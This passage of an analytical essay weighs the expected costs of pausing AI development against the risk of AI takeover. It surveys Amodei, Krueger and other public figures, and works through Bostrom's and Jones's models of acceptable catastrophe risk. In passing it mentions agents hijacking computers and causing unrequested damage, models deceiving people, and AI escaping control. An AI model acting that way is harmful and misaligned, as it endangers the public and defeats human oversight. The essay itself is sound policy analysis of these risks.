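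Someone who opposes a slowdown today can still benefit from having the option to slow down later. Suppose a slowdown would cut p by a fifth but lose 1 point, and that p is equally likely to turn out to be 2% or 18%, which averages 10%, as before. For someone with a D of 40, slowing down now would save only 0.8 points, less than the 1 point lost. If they could wait until they knew p, they would slow down only at 18%, where it would save 0.036 × 40 = 1.44 points, for a net gain of 0.44. There is an even chance of that, so having the tools ready is worth 0.22 points to them. A person who gave 60% to r being 1 could therefore sign the letter while opposing a slowdown now, provided they expected to learn p in time.

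In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slowing the rate at which companies make AI more capable. Amodei's reasons were that AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their successors and that the attack on Hugging Face showed agents doing damage nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

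Much of his case is about how much a delay would lower p. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He also considers the harm delay can do, writing that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make models safe and letting outsiders check, without halting training.

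Amodei (2026) repeated his opposition to a full stop in November, calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. In the formula, p₁ therefore depends on what people do during the delay as well as on how long it lasts.

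The AI researcher David Krueger goes much further than Amodei, calling for an immediate, indefinite moratorium on frontier development. In The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, he says that AI companies' work "could kill us all". A few days before Amodei published his September essay, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Both rely on a substantial p and on the deaths of people now alive, so their stated reasons would still hold even if r were 1.

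The opponents gave different reasons. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, which implies that an industry-wide slowdown would lower p very little. President Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and argues that the United States must stay ahead of China. Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) notes that OpenAI withheld the full version of an early model, GPT-2, in 2019 over fears that now look exaggerated. It also argues that limits would favour large firms, which can absorb the cost of complying. In China, the Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

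| Who | Position | Part of the calculation their stated reason concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Signers of the letter | Build the means to slow down | How high p may become, and the ability to lower it |
| Amodei | Slow down without stopping | The fall in p for each year gained; the cost of a full stop |
| Krueger | Stop now, indefinitely | A high p; the deaths of people now alive |
| Zuckerberg | No industry-wide slowdown | A small fall in p |
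| Trump | No new controls | A p near zero; the cost of losing ground to China |
| Blaze Media | No government control over the pace | Doubts about p; the cost to small firms and to freedom |
| Global Times | Rejects the plan | A cost that would fall mainly on China |

It would be unfair to read indifference into these reasons, since none of them is that a takeover would be acceptable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came closest to saying what control is worth. He backed "deliberate pacing" and said that AI that isn't helping humanity and under human control is "not worth pursuing", which supports a large D.

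Even if the opponents are right about p, D still matters. Suppose someone agrees with Trump that takeover is very unlikely and puts p at 0.1%. A pause that eliminated the risk but lost 1 point in other ways would be worthwhile only if D were above 1,000, ten times the figure used here. Someone who counts only people now alive might never put D that high. But someone who accepts Bostrom's figures for the future, and doesn't think AI systems would make equally good use of it, would put D far above 1,000, so a p of 0.1% wouldn't settle the question for them.

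## Can acceleration be defended while still counting takeover as a catastrophe?

A pause is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents, (p₀ − p₁) × D, is greater than c, the harm done by waiting. Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of takeover without and with a pause, and D is how bad takeover would be. Most opponents of a pause think takeover is unlikely or wouldn't be so bad. But someone could believe that AI might well kill everyone, think this would be terrible, and still want to go fast because people will die during the delay.

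In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom defends acceleration while counting an AI catastrophe as the death of everyone alive and assigning no value to whatever AI systems might build afterwards. About 170,000 people already die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, where people can avoid the risk by refusing to play.

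### Why a 97% risk can lengthen lives

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly life expectancy at birth minus the median age, and that with it, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. At that constant risk, a person would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average.

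Suppose a launch kills everyone at once with probability x. It gives people more years on average than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

Each person loses 40 years if the launch fails but gains 1,360 if it succeeds, so a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone would just about break even. Someone can accept this calculation and still think extinction is harmful.

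The cutoff depends on how much longer and better life would become. If superintelligence added only 20 years to a remaining 40, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 1 − 40/120, or about 67%.

### How long to wait

People don't have to choose between now and never, because they can wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, people face a yearly death rate of m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). Safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate, s. People get the most years on average if they launch once the risk has fallen to

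(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

With each year of waiting, about 2.5% of people lose their chance of a very long life. Waiting also reduces everyone's risk, by an amount proportional to the risk still left. Once little risk is left, the reduction from another year no longer outweighs the loss.

The table applies his formula to two starting risks.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
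|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In Bostrom's argument, the longest waits come from a high starting risk and moderate safety progress. Very slow progress makes waiting nearly pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Even so, a nine-year wait is much longer than the extra year or two of research that Amodei hoped to gain by slowing down, so the argument doesn't always favour haste.

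The model also overstates the harm of short delays. Its death rate of 2.5% implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. The current death rate is lower because much of the world's population is young, so the first years of a delay would involve roughly a third as many deaths as the model implies.

Bostrom then accounts for how people value their lives. If someone discounts the future by 3% a year, the later centuries of a 1,400-year life count for very little, and the nine-year wait in the table becomes about eleven. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait falls to about seven years, because each year of delay postpones something better.

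People may also value each extra year less as their lives get longer. As Bostrom notes, few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. By a typical estimate from health economics, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much (35^0.74). That lowers the cutoff in the simple gamble from 97% to about 93%. In his fuller models, this adjustment favors waiting somewhat longer but doesn't change the overall pattern.

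### Getting there fast, then stopping

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker ones. Once it does, they can test that system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then several years at roughly the earlier pace, and very slow progress after that.

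If he is right, a month of delay improves safety far more just after the system exists than earlier. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. In some, it's also worth speeding up the earlier stage so that the pause can start sooner. He sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also models safety tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its chance of causing catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk would fail about four tests in five. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but are of little use for distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. When tests are available, it's better to choose the launch date based on the results than to fix it in advance. As Bostrom says, this only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

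The case for hurrying towards a pause also depends on someone being able to pause. A leading company could pause to take extra precautions until its rivals caught up, but Bostrom notes that leads are now only a few months long. A government could impose a longer pause, although he worries that it would exempt the military or never lift the ban. An international ban would be harder to evade but might also be harder to end. During any pause, computer hardware could keep improving, so AI might advance more suddenly afterwards. These problems are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they also weaken the case for hurrying towards one. Speeding up the early stage means giving up some safety research to reach the pause sooner, which isn't worthwhile if competition then prevents the pause.

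Fewer people would die during a delay if doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence. If people were confident that death rates would fall by 90% within five years, they could expect a 50-year delay to involve about as many deaths as 9.5 years at today's rates (5 + 45 × 0.1). Bostrom considers this possibility, but critics objected that he never estimates how likely it is, even though his case rests on deaths from ageing and disease. He replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, and that AI might speed it up before superintelligence arrives. He sees this as another reason to start any pause as late as possible.

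### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, adopting the person-affecting view and leaving the impersonal one for later work. Replying to critics, he said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as his overall position, but that it might be part of a more plausible one, so its implications were worth working out. He had worked out the consequences of the opposite view in earlier papers.

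Some critics answered that people now alive care about what happens after them, so leaving this out misrepresents their interests. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on current citizens than on the distant future. That seems right, but even modest concern for the future can change the answer. One commenter rebuilt the model to assume that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. People who care only about their own lifespan would do best to wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32%, with an average of 774 years to live. If they gave up a tenth of those years, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of about 16%.

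Critics also expect people to quote the result without its limits. One predicted a motte-and-bailey, in which people use the surgery comparison to make acceleration sound desirable, then retreat to a technically correct calculation when challenged. Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". But his abstract also contains the much more memorable claim that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

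In footnote 21, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that the simple model would therefore also favour killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% 1,400 years each, because the average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40. Most people would find this monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have descendants. The commenter concluded that Bostrom's gamble must be at least as bad.

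Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he didn't mean a 97% risk was acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. The killing would also leave the survivors vastly better off than the victims, which some egalitarians would reject even if everyone had started with the same chance of surviving. These are fair replies, but they appeal to values that a calculation of average lifespan ignores. If fairness and the wrongness of killing can count against the 97% massacre, then other values the calculation ignores, such as consent and the survival of humanity, can count against the gamble.

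In his concluding section, Bostrom goes further and says the highest tolerable chance of launching a misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be 100% on the simple model's assumptions, because such a system might not kill everyone. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, well below the 97% cutoff. But this reasoning only holds if the survivors live 1,400 years. AI systems that let people live wouldn't necessarily cure their diseases, and some commenters worried that survivors could end up with lives worse than death.

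The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is one of the harshest critics of Bostrom's analysis. He notes that Bostrom still believes in extinction risk and hasn't become a successionist, but objects that the calculation is too narrow. He calls the passage limiting the analysis to existing people a kind of "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that others draw. He also thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this half of the analysis first.

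Häggström also objects that Bostrom mostly measures people's well-being and ignores what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but he doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. A defender of speed could answer that nobody asks for the consent of the people who will die during a delay. But most people would survive a delay and could still choose to launch later, whereas a failed launch would kill everyone.

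### How much risk is prosperity worth?

The economist Charles Jones reaches much lower cutoffs when AI mainly makes people richer. In the basic model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life is worth about six years' consumption to an average American today, so a 1% risk is about as bad as a 6% cut in consumption, and people should accept it for a 10% gain. As they grow richer, though, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

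How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so people should go on for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, so people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. A yearly risk of 2% would be as bad as a 12% cut in consumption, so they should never start.

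Jones then treats extinction as a single risk that people take when they adopt AI, and asks how large that risk could be before adoption became a mistake. The answers are very different if AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI brings 10% growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
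|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9% figure only to 7.1%, because of the ceiling. Longer life doesn't run into that ceiling, and it offsets the risk of extinction directly, since both change people's chances of being alive. Most of the gap between the 29% in the table and Bostrom's 97% arises because Jones assumes that AI doubles lifespans, while Bostrom assumes that it multiplies them by 35. In a simple calculation without discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 1 − 1/2, or 50%.

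In Jones's models, discounting the future less doesn't always lower the acceptable risk. If AI only brings infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, it rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result comes from a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it, and Jones notes that it may be better to delay until the risk can be lowered. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that a pause is sometimes best.

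Jones also warns that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He says many people would think extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. The same equivalence caused a problem for Bostrom in footnote 21.

People who accept some risk from AI can still support spending to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. The risk in this model includes both people using AI to make a deadly virus and AI systems acting on their own.

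In Jones's main example, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1%, but in about a third of them it was zero because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation the same size as today's population raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

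Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. A person who cares only about people now alive can therefore favour both building AI quickly and spending enormous sums on safety. The deaths that a pause would cause do not justify neglecting safety research.

### Three routes to acceleration

People can therefore favour speed because they think p is low, D is low, or c is high. Different evidence bears on each of these beliefs.

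| Reason for speed | Evidence that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Takeover is unlikely (low p) | AI systems escaping control, or control methods failing as systems improve |
| Takeover wouldn't be very bad (low D) | Signs that likely successors would be unconscious, cruel or wasteful; good arguments that nothing they built could make up for killing people now alive |
| Waiting costs too much (high c) | Treatments for ageing that don't need superintelligence; signs that superintelligence wouldn't lengthen life much; clear evidence that people would refuse the gamble |

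If researchers discovered a cheap drug that stopped ageing, Bostrom's case for speed would lose most of its force, but people who think takeover is unlikely, or that it would be fine, would have little reason to change their minds. If researchers instead showed that the risk was 50% rather than 20%, people who rely on a low probability of takeover would lose their main argument, but those who think takeover harmless would not change their minds. That increase in risk would also raise the best wait under Bostrom's formula from eight months to nine years, assuming safety improves by 10% a year.

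The high-cost route also works only if F, the value of the human-run future, counts for little or nothing. A one-year delay would deprive about 62 million people of up to 1,360 extra years of life each, or roughly 8 × 10¹⁰ years in total. In Thornley's charity example, the future holds 10¹⁷ lives of 70 years, or 7 × 10¹⁸ years. If an AI-run future were worthless, lowering the risk of takeover by one in 80 million would be enough to justify a year's delay. So anyone who gives the human-run future full weight can't oppose a delay only because people would die during it. They also have to argue that the delay wouldn't reduce the risk, or that AI systems would use the future about as well as people would.
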